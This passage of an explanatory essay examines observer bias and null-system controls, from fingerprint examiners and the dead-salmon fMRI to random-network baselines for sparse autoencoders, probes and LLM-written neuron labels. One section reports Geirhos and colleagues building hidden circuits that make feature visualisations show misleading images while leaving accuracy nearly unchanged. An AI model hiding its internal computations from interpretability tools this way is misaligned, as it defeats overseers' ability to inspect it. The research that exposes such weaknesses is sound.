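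The students both trained the rats and scored their runs. They may have scored doubtful runs generously, or they may have taught the "bright" rats better by handling them more patiently. A second scorer who didn't know the labels would have separated these explanations. The experiment is also smaller than its 60 rats suggest, because Rosenthal gave the expectation to only 12 students. The size of the effect was soon disputed. Two other psychologists published data on expectation and rats in 1966, and a re-analysis of their figures led to a somewhat different interpretation.

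### Fingerprint examiners and their own old cases

A fingerprint can't respond to the person studying it, so one of these explanations doesn't apply to fingerprint examination. Examiners compare a mark from a crime scene, often smudged or incomplete, with a clean print from a suspect, and decide whether the same finger made both.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. All five had agreed to be tested at an unannounced time in the following year. For each examiner, the researchers retrieved from the archives a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague then showed the examiner the same pair, saying it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid train bombing case. One examiner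 still called it a match, three called it a definite non-match, and one could not decide.

Nobody re-tested the five examiners without the Madrid story, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners pairs they had judged seven months before, with no misleading information, and the examiners repeated 89 per cent of their matches. If each of the five had an 11 per cent chance of changing, four or more would change in about one in 1,500 such groups. Harder prints and a longer gap could raise each examiner's chance of changing, but even at 30 per cent, four or more would change in only about one group in 32. Most of the changes that Ulery and colleagues saw were also to "inconclusive", whereas three of the five examiners who heard the Madrid story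 changed from a match to an exclusion.

The story therefore probably changed the verdicts, but it was an extreme one. A colleague's word that the FBI had got this pair wrong would be good evidence in ordinary life, although the researchers had told the examiners to ignore it.

Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, used milder information, such as news that the suspect had confessed. Six examiners each re-judged eight of their own old cases, half of them with such information. They changed four of the 24 decisions made with the information and two of the 24 made without it. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that 17 per cent of judgements changed, which is the four out of 24, but leaves out the 8 per cent that changed without the information. If the six changes had fallen at random, four or more would have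 landed in the half with information about one time in three, so this is weak evidence, although people have often cited it as strong.

Other results differ. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 specialists and 86 medical students the same six comparisons. Participants saw conclusions attributed to a famous expert, conclusions attributed to an ordinary trained examiner, or none. The conclusions influenced both groups, but they influenced the students more strongly. They made the specialists more reluctant to declare a match, and the specialists who saw them made 4 errors, against 46 by the students. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, found no effect of hiding case information from examiners.

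*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found effects of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines, but still describes the research as "in its infancy". *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025), published by the American forensic standards body OSAC, lists the effect on fingerprint examiners as a question that needs more research. The safest reading is that a strong suggestion can overturn a trained examiner's judgement of a difficult print, while the effect of everyday case information is uncertain and may be small.

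These studies recorded verdicts, so they can't show whether the examiners saw different details in the prints or required the prints to agree more closely before calling a match. The caution of Langenburg's specialists looks more like the second. Either way, the remedy is to let examiners judge the prints before they hear anything about the case.

### Assessors in clinical trials

Medical trials provide much more data. In some trials, two assessors judge the same patients, but only one knows which treatment each patient received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, pooled trials of this kind with yes-or-no outcomes. The assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated the odds ratio for its effect by 36 per cent on average, although they misclassified a median of only 3 per cent of patients.

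An invented trial shows how so few errors can do so much. Suppose that the blinded assessor finds 15 of 100 treated patients still ill, and 20 of 100 untreated ones. The odds ratio compares the odds of being ill in the two groups:

(15/85) ÷ (20/80) = 0.71

Now suppose that the other assessor gives the treatment the benefit of the doubt, calling three of the ill treated patients well and three of the well untreated patients ill:

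(12/88) ÷ (23/77) = 0.46

The second figure is 35 per cent lower than the first, which makes the treatment look much better, even though the two assessors agree about 194 of the 200 patients. Serious bias is therefore possible even when assessors agree about almost every patient, if their few disagreements all go in the same direction.

Researchers disagree about the average size of the effect. Many have compared blinded trials with separate unblinded trials, which gives them far more data. Hróbjartsson, in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, considers this less reliable, because double-blind trials may also be larger and better run. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled both kinds of comparison from 47 studies. Two other reviews, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* and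 *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020), compared separate trials. In the table, a ratio below 1 means treatments looked better without blinding.

| Source | What it compares | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Two assessors of the same patients, subjective outcomes | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Assessors within the same trials | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
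| Pitre and colleagues | Assessors in separate trials | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Assessors in separate trials, adjusted for other differences | 1.04 (0.88–1.22) |
| *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* | Assessors in separate trials, all outcomes together | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
| *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* | Trials reported as double-blind and trials that were not | 1.02 (0.90–1.13) |

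Some of the results near 1 make sense if the bias is larger for outcomes that require more judgement. Assessors can hardly disagree about whether a patient has died, so including deaths dilutes any bias in the more subjective outcomes. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies* also reports substantial overestimates when unblinded assessors judge subjective outcomes. The 2020 review allows for another possibility, that blinding matters less than most people believe.

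The comparisons that use the same patients are the most convincing because they rule out differences in treatment. The assessors must have either seen or recorded the patients differently, and blinding the assessors prevents both.

### Measurements in the laboratory

Holman and colleagues looked for a similar bias in evolutionary biology. They paired blind studies with similar studies that were not blind, and extracted the results without knowing which was which. In 53 of 83 pairs, the study without blinding reported the larger effect. They estimate that effects in the studies without blinding were about 27 per cent larger on average, but this is very rough, since converting their confidence interval in the same way gives a range of 2 to 68 per cent. The blind studies also tended to be larger, with about 66 subjects on average against 39, so they may have differed in other ways. In a computer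 search of thousands of papers, those without blinding had a higher share of statistically significant findings, but Holman and colleagues found no difference when they looked only at exact p-values.

*Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* reports that, among animal studies of multiple sclerosis, those with unblinded scoring found effects about 40 per cent larger, while those that did not assign animals to groups at random found effects about twice as large. If both differences reflect bias, they suggest that the assignment of animals introduced more bias than the scoring did, and that blinding the scorer would not have removed it.

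A small comparison in *Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results* is especially similar to the work of reading a network. The same person measured C-boutons, a type of connection on motor nerve cells, with and without knowing which samples came from the experimental group. The raw measurements were not dramatically different, but the two groups differed significantly only when the assessor knew which was which. With only one assessor, the comparison shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

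Observer bias matters little when the real effect is much larger. Ants usually attack strangers and tolerate nestmates, and the researchers who score the fights often know which ants are nestmates. *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition* finds confirmation bias in this work, but concludes that most of the unblinded results are robust because the real difference in aggression is much greater than the bias.

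### People who read neural networks

These experiments tested students, fingerprint examiners, doctors and biologists. Applying their results to interpretability researchers is an inference, and it is stronger for some parts of the work than for others.

The weights and the input fix a network's activations, so a researcher's hopes can't change them the way von Osten's posture changed his horse's tapping. But the researcher chooses the inputs, and when the input is a question to a language model about its own behaviour, the wording can give away the expected answer, much as von Osten's posture did. To prevent this, someone who doesn't know the hypothesis would have to write the questions, because blinding only the person who scores the replies would leave the cues in the wording.

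Naming a latent is closer to fingerprint work, because the text snippets can't respond to the person judging them. If the fingerprint results carry over, a suggested name should influence the judge most when the snippets fit it loosely, and hardly at all when they share an obvious subject, such as the same bridge.

Researchers could measure this directly by showing several groups the same snippets and giving one group the name that the latent's discoverers chose, another a plausible wrong name, and a third no name. Some people should also judge the same snippets twice with no suggestion, to provide the baseline that the Madrid experiment lacked. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference like the one between 17 and 8 per cent, the researchers would need about 250 judgements with a suggestion and 250 without, roughly ten times as many as Dror and Charlton had. Blinded audits of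 whole models test the broader question of whether a team can find a problem that nobody has described to it.

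## Analyses run on systems with nothing to find

Blinding can't catch a pattern that the analysis itself produces, just as it couldn't have caught the mesosomes. To catch this kind of error, researchers can run the whole analysis on a null system, where there is nothing to find, and check whether a pattern still appears. Two examples from biology show how much apparent structure an analysis can produce from such a system.

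### A salmon in a brain scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow nerve cell activity. It measures these changes in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels. To find the parts of the brain involved in a task, researchers usually run a separate statistical test on each voxel.

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) reports an fMRI scan of a dead salmon. The researchers showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They counted a voxel as active if a difference that large between photographs and rest would occur by chance in fewer than one test in a thousand, and they ignored groups of fewer than three voxels. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and some of them formed a cluster inside the brain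 cavity.

With 8,064 tests at that threshold, chance should produce about 8,064 × 0.001 = 8 active voxels. If the voxels were independent, the probability of finding none would be 0.999^8064, or about 1 in 3,200. The standard processing blurs neighbouring voxels together, so they are not independent, and false positives tend to come in clumps, which look more like brain regions than scattered specks do.

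The bluntest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 8,064, or about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two subtler corrections and found no active voxels with either, even at a more lenient setting of 25 per cent.

Researchers already knew about these corrections, and all the major software packages included them. In the journal version of the work, Bennett, Baird and colleagues counted how many fMRI studies from 2008 had used one. In *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 studies had, as had between 60 and 75 per cent of studies in four other journals. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 posters had.

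Correction with a strict threshold also hides weak effects that are real. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that brain images should show results below the threshold in fainter colours instead of leaving those areas blank. In one of their examples, a cluster that seemed to be active on only one side of the brain turned out to have a weaker counterpart on the other.

Bennett and colleagues also warn about a related error that their corrections don't fix. If researchers select voxels because they correlate strongly with a task, then report that correlation from the same data, the figure will be too high even when the effect is real. The same happens if someone searches tens of thousands of latents for the one that best tracks a topic, then quotes its score on the texts used for the search. Measuring the chosen latent on new texts avoids the problem.

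### Einstein from noise

Biologists use cryo-electron microscopy to work out the shapes of proteins from pictures of many frozen copies. Each picture is so noisy that the protein barely shows, so they line the pictures up and average them. One way to do this is to shift each picture until it best matches a template, an image of roughly what they expect to see, before averaging.

In a famous demonstration, the template is a photograph of Albert Einstein and the pictures contain only random noise. Teaching slides from NYSBC (2023), a structural biology centre in New York, show that aligning 1,000 such pictures to the template and averaging them produces an image that looks like Einstein.

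Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, analyse the procedure mathematically, and the main idea takes only a few lines. Score the match between a noise picture and the template by multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the results. At any fixed position, this score averages zero, because noise is as likely to disagree with the template as to agree. But the alignment step keeps the position with the highest score, and the highest of many numbers that average zero is nearly always positive. With *M* pictures,

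match between the average picture and the template = (1/*M*) × (sum of the highest score for each picture)

The right-hand side is an average of mostly positive numbers, so it does not shrink towards zero as *M* grows. If there were 100 independent positions and the scores had a standard deviation of 1, the highest would average about 2.5. The random part of each pixel shrinks in proportion to 1/√*M*, so averaging 1,000 pictures reduces it to about 3 per cent and leaves the template.

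Balanov and colleagues also prove that the average copies the template's Fourier phases, which determine where edges and outlines fall. The strengths of the components can differ from the template's, so the result is a recognisable but imperfect Einstein. The phase error falls in proportion to 1/*M*. More data therefore makes the false image clearer, although sharpening with more data is normally a good sign.

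The alignment causes the bias because the shift applied to each picture depends on that picture's own noise. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) extends the analysis to rotations, which real proteins require. *Structure from Noise* (2025) finds a related bias at an earlier stage, when software uses a template to decide which patches of an image contain a protein.

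Four papers argued about an HIV protein structure published in 2013 in the same journal. According to Balanov and colleagues, the main question was whether the images contained any protein or only noise. The Einstein demonstration shows that noise could have produced a plausible structure, but not that it did. Researchers can do a simple check by aligning the same images to a different template. Noise will reproduce whichever template they use, while a real protein should look much the same with either.

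Blondlot probably made a similar error when he found beams of N-rays where theory had led him to look. In cryo-electron microscopy, the template contains the expected image, so the software can produce the error even if nobody hopes for a particular answer.

### Random weights and random labels

Researchers can easily make a null system from a neural network. They keep the architecture and replace the trained weights with random numbers, which removes everything the network learned.

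In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on networks whose weights had been randomised. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that the maps can still look plausible. A likely reason is that a map can look sensible just by tracing the outlines of objects, which are in the photograph regardless of what the network has learned.

Probes have a different weakness, because a probe is itself a trained classifier and may learn the task on its own. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. Suppose a probe is supposed to read each word's part of speech from a network's activations. For the control task, the researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label, such as "noun" for "quickly", and keep that label wherever the word appears. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising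 which word has which label. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes both reach 95 per cent accuracy on parts of speech, but one reaches 90 per cent on the control task and the other 60. Their selectivities are 5 and 35 points. The second probe's result is better evidence about the network because that probe is worse at memorising.

High selectivity still doesn't show that the network learned the property in training. A network with random weights also passes on information about which word it received, and a probe may be able to use that. Testing for this requires training probes on a network with random weights, as well as on random labels.

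### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this kind on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made three random versions of each model. The first was the model before training. For the second, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third was made the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) when it enters the network.

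Heap and colleagues then trained SAEs on many layers of each version and automatically scored 100 latents from each SAE. They gave a language model snippets of text that activated a latent, and it generated a description of the latent. They then gave it new snippets with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to predict whether those tokens activated the latent. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

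The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model tested, which is the most similar to the models people want to understand. In smaller models the trained version scored better, and an earlier study of single-layer networks had also found a clear difference.

Heap and colleagues also included a control that should fail. They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so that "music" in one sentence had nothing in common with "music" in the next. The scores fell almost to the level of guessing. So the automatic score does respond to whether the same token produces similar activations each time.

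The invented film-review network shows how a random network can pass. Suppose its weights are random:

A = 0.4*p* − 1.1*c* + 0.7*m*

B = 0.9*p* + 0.2*c* − 0.5*m*

This network is useless for scoring reviews. It gives "A wonderful film" an unfavourable score, 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5. But praise still moves the activations in a fixed direction, (0.4, 0.9), and music moves them in another, (0.7, −0.5). An SAE could learn a dictionary entry for each, and the description "mentions of music" would fit the second one perfectly.

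The same reasoning applies to larger networks. If the activations are a sum of feature directions, multiplying them by any weight matrix gives a sum of new directions with the same strengths. Real networks also have steps that are not simple multiplication. When Heap and colleagues passed invented data through small random networks with such steps, the output still looked as if it combined a few features at a time. Random input with no features also looked more like this after passing through the networks. Random networks may therefore preserve structure from the text, create their own, or both, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more.

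They did find a difference between trained and random networks, but not in the usual scores. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract subjects, but stayed low in the random models.

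A typical latent from the fully random version of the largest model has top snippets that mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark, so it evidently responds to the token "Stark". Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and also matched their descriptions well. An average score over 100 latents hides this difference between the models, because a latent that responds to one token is easy to describe and so scores high.

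### Partly random autoencoders on a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead used a trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random.

They first trained four popular types of SAE on invented data whose true features they knew. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers built from about 20 of 3,200 features. They counted a feature as found if some dictionary entry pointed in nearly the same direction. When all features were equally common, the TopK type found 99.9 per cent of them. The other three found almost none, although they accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the data. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK found 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common features. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the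 variation.

So an SAE can rebuild the data fairly well from the wrong features. How often this happens depends on how many features the data has per dimension. Heap and colleagues ran a similar test with 512 features in 256 dimensions, or 2 per dimension, and a standard SAE with the right settings recovered nearly all of them. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension.

Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. An SAE's encoder determines how strongly each latent activates, and its decoder holds the dictionary of directions. The researchers either froze the decoder's directions at random values, let them move only a limited distance from a random start, or froze the encoder's directions at random values. They trained everything else normally.

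The table shows results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. "Rebuilding" is the share of variation that the SAE accounts for. "Probing" is the accuracy of the single best latent at recognising a topic, where guessing gives 0.5. "Editing" measures whether changing latents can, for example, move Paris to Japan in the model's answers while leaving French as the language Parisians speak.

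| Autoencoder | Rebuilding | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. Those baseline scores come from two different baselines, each the best at its task, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. In a fuller set of comparisons across three layers of two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for rebuilding, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so some of the remaining differences may be real but too small to detect.

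The baseline that comes closest is also less random than it sounds. Its dictionary entries had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. An entry at that limit has a component of 0.8 along its starting direction and √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along a direction that training chose. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2,304 = 0.02, so training can make an entry's similarity to a useful direction about thirty times what chance would typically produce. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with any given feature, but an entry can carry a lot of information about a feature at a much lower similarity.

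They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 parts to be set by training. Probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their case better than the main comparison, though a setup with 0.31 parts set by training is still far from random.

The scores for automatic descriptions should be interpreted with similar care. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the baseline with the nearly random dictionary scored 0.87 or 0.88. But the encoder determines which texts activate a latent, and this baseline's encoder was trained freely. The baseline with a fixed random encoder is a fairer comparison, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7.

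The most worrying result is from probing, where a dictionary of random directions came within 0.03 of a trained one. This is probably because the test picks the best of 73,728 latents, and among so many, some will line up with a topic by luck. This resembles the salmon's problem, except that the trained model does contain information about the topic. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned the model's own features.

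### A significance test with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* begins with a demonstration modelled on the dead salmon study. It gives BERT, a language model from 2018, random weights and runs it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Many of the patterns in its activations correlate with whether the review is favourable, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. A probe also predicts favourability better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to deal with, because it may reflect a real ability that does not depend on BERT's training.

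The paper's appendix proposes a test for this. Train the same probe on the real network and on *B* random versions of it, and count how many random versions score at least as high as the real one. Then

*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) ÷ (*B* + 1)

If training made no difference, the real network would be one more draw from the same pool, equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all *B* + 1 networks. It would therefore come first with probability 1/(*B* + 1). With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21 = 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If two of the 20 did as well as the real one, *p* would be 3/21 = 0.14.

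Twenty random networks are enough for one test, but researchers usually probe every layer. For twelve layers, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 12 = 0.0042, and reaching that takes at least 239 random networks. Comparing the real network's best layer with the best layer of each random network is a single test, so 20 random networks are enough again.

The appendix applies the test to three properties, using 100 random networks for each:

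| Property | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better, with a peak in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Much better even before the first layer | Last layers significantly better |

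BERT may still have learned something about opinions, despite the first result. The probe's input was the average of the activations in a sentence, and even with random weights this average reflects which words the sentence contains. Words like "wonderful" and "dull" are enough to classify many reviews. The trained network's advantage over the random ones also grew in the later layers, although it never became significant.

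For the locations, the random versions kept the trained embeddings. A probe on those embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced the figure to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. So the network adds something to its representation of places, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

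With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 0.0099. If each of the twelve layers counts as a separate test, this is above the corrected threshold, so the result for parts of speech is less secure than it looks.

### What a match with a random network means

The salmon comparison is unfair to interpretability research in one respect. The fish's brain was doing nothing, so every voxel that appeared active was a false positive. A random network still processes the text it receives, so the finding that one of its latents responds to "Stark" is correct. It becomes wrong only if researchers present the latent as something the network learned or as a step in its reasoning.

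Heap and colleagues claim only that the average scores don't show whether SAEs capture what trained networks learn, not that SAEs fail to do so. Their paper used to be called *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, but the new title focuses on the problem with the scores. Korznikov and colleagues also describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict against SAEs.

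This defence is fair, and the difference in entropy supports it. But a score that is equally high for trained and random networks can't support a claim that an SAE has found what the network learned, even if the claim is true. Papers that relied mainly on such scores need other evidence.

Another reply is that better methods will solve these problems without new statistical rules. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many proposed improvements, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are already statistical remedies. It also accepts that such tests are unnecessary in exploratory work, where the aim is to generate ideas.

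A more practical difficulty is choosing the right null system, because each one removes something different:

| Null system | What a better score on the real system suggests |
|---|---|
| Random labels for words | The probe is doing more than memorising |
| New random embeddings at every occurrence | The result depends on tokens keeping their identity |
| All weights random | Training added something to what the text and architecture provide |
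| Random layers, trained embeddings | The later layers added something |
| Random dictionary, trained network | Training the SAE's dictionary added something |

A poorly chosen null can make a sound result look false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations as an option that takes little compute, since they need no new training. They suit claims about single units, because a rotation mixes the units together. But a linear probe fitted to the rotated activations can score the same as before, because its weights can rotate to match. A researcher who used this null for a linear probe would always find that the real network did no better, whatever it had learned.

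Chess gives some reason to think that better measures can distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite a study that found SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because many concepts correspond to rare words, which a random network passes on intact. A list of chess moves has no word for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, so a network has to compute it from the moves.

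## Features named from selected examples

The latent that responded to "Stark" in a random network had an accurate name, but many latents in trained networks do not. This is because researchers usually name a unit or latent by reading the ten or twenty text snippets that activate it most strongly and writing down what those snippets have in common.

Researchers still use versions of this method. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes running about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text through a language model and labelling each of an SAE's 131,072 latents with the five tokens that activated it most. This produced labels for 99 per cent of the latents. But any latent that activates on enough different tokens gets a label this way, so the figure mainly shows that nearly all the latents activated at least once.

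### What the top twenty leave out

Suppose a researcher has a million snippets from film reviews and a latent that activates on 6,000 of them. The top 20 are all about film music, so the researcher names the latent "film music". A full count would give this:

| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About film music | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| About something else | 5,520 | 993,880 | 999,400 |
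| Total | 6,000 | 994,000 | 1,000,000 |

Treat the name as a prediction of when the latent activates. *Precision* is the share of snippets fitting the name on which the latent really is active, and *recall* is the share of the latent's active snippets that fit the name:

precision = 480 ÷ 600 = 0.80

recall = 480 ÷ 6,000 = 0.08

(Papers that treat the latent as a detector for film music use the two words the other way round.)

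The name fits all of the top 20 snippets but only 8 per cent of the 6,000. The other 5,520 might be about songs, noisy cinemas or actors' voices, in which case "sound" would be a better name. A random sample of 20 would have revealed the problem, because only one or two would have been about film music.

The researcher could reply that strong activations matter more than weak ones. If the latent activates at an average strength of 10 on the film-music snippets and 1 on the others, film music accounts for 4,800 of the total activation of 10,320, or 47 per cent. This is fair, but it assumes that the rest of the network mostly ignores the weak activations, and nobody can tell from the snippets whether it does.

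### A neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined single neurons in BERT's last layer using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they began with dates and described events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Among sentences from novels, they described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. Anyone who used only one collection would have reached a clear and confident conclusion about what the neuron responds to.

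To find out how common this was, two people read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether it contained top sentences or randomly selected ones. Some sets of top sentences were for neurons, and others were for random directions in the space of activations.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both readers saw a pattern | One did | Neither did |
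|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 | 11 | 14 |

The last row shows how readily people find patterns. On average, each of the two readers saw a pattern in 33 per cent of the random sets ((2 × 4 + 11) ÷ 58). The same calculation for the top sentences gives 84 per cent for neurons and 91 per cent for random directions. Those rates are too high to be explained by readers' readiness to find patterns, so most of the patterns in the top sentences were real. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of meaning. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

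Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Similarly, someone who looked up only the northernmost towns in Norway might conclude that "north" means fishing ports, and someone who did this for Australia might conclude that it means tropical heat. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions with a more general meaning, so they don't claim that every label is an illusion. They recommend testing a label on several collections.

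*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect its own results. It studies neurons that predict one particular next token, which should behave more consistently, and it uses the Pile, a dataset assembled from many smaller ones. The top examples for each neuron came from at least two of these smaller datasets. This is a sensible precaution, but two sources are not many, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

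### Pictures built to maximise activation

A feature visualisation doesn't depend on a collection of inputs, but it can still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues designed networks to fool the method. They started with a unit that responds to feathers and added a small circuit containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic pictures the method produces. For a photograph, the circuit outputs the feather unit's activation, but for a synthetic picture it outputs the activation of a unit that responds to doughnuts. The feature visualisation of the circuit's output therefore shows a doughnut, although that output doesn't respond to doughnuts in photographs.

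With a small change, the circuit could make the visualisation show any picture, including the Mona Lisa. Installing such circuits throughout the last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A second technique, which needs no classifier, made all 512 units in one layer of another network look nearly identical without changing that network's accuracy.

Few people would build such a network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary network, Inception-V1. They made a visualisation for each class of object and compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs. Through about the first two-thirds of the layers, a visualisation of a cat was roughly as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of anything else. Its similarity to photographs of cats rose only in the last third.

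They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. This is a little harsh for the earliest layers, because a picture can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. The result is more damaging for visualisations of the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

They also prove that knowing what activates a unit most and least cannot guarantee a good prediction for any other input. Suppose one unit in the film-review network has an activation of 2 when a review contains both praise and music, and 0 otherwise. A second unit has an activation of 2 when a review contains either. For both units, "Wonderful music" gives the maximum and "A dull film" gives the minimum. But on "A wonderful film" the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 2. Someone who knows only the two extremes can do no better than guess 1,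 which is wrong by half the range in both cases. This is a worst case, and the proof does not show that typical units are this hard to predict. Top text snippets have the same weakness, since they come from one end of the range.

### Labels written and scored by language models

Nobody can read snippets for hundreds of thousands of units, so researchers have used language models to read them instead. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. GPT-4 also used each label to predict activations, as the labelling model did in the later tests on random networks. In this study, the score was the correlation between predicted and real activations.

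According to OpenAI's summary of the work, over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. OpenAI also said that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation that could fail on unfamiliar text.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of these labels. They counted about 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, or 0.6 per cent of the total, and drew 300 of them at random. For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. Average precision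 was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, did not activate on a sentence about Thursday but activated on one about the Declaration of Independence.

The original score missed such errors because it used only ten snippets, five from the top and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is wrong. But if one snippet in 10,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random snippets does is

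1 − 0.9999⁵ ≈ 0.0005

so the label will almost certainly get a perfect score.

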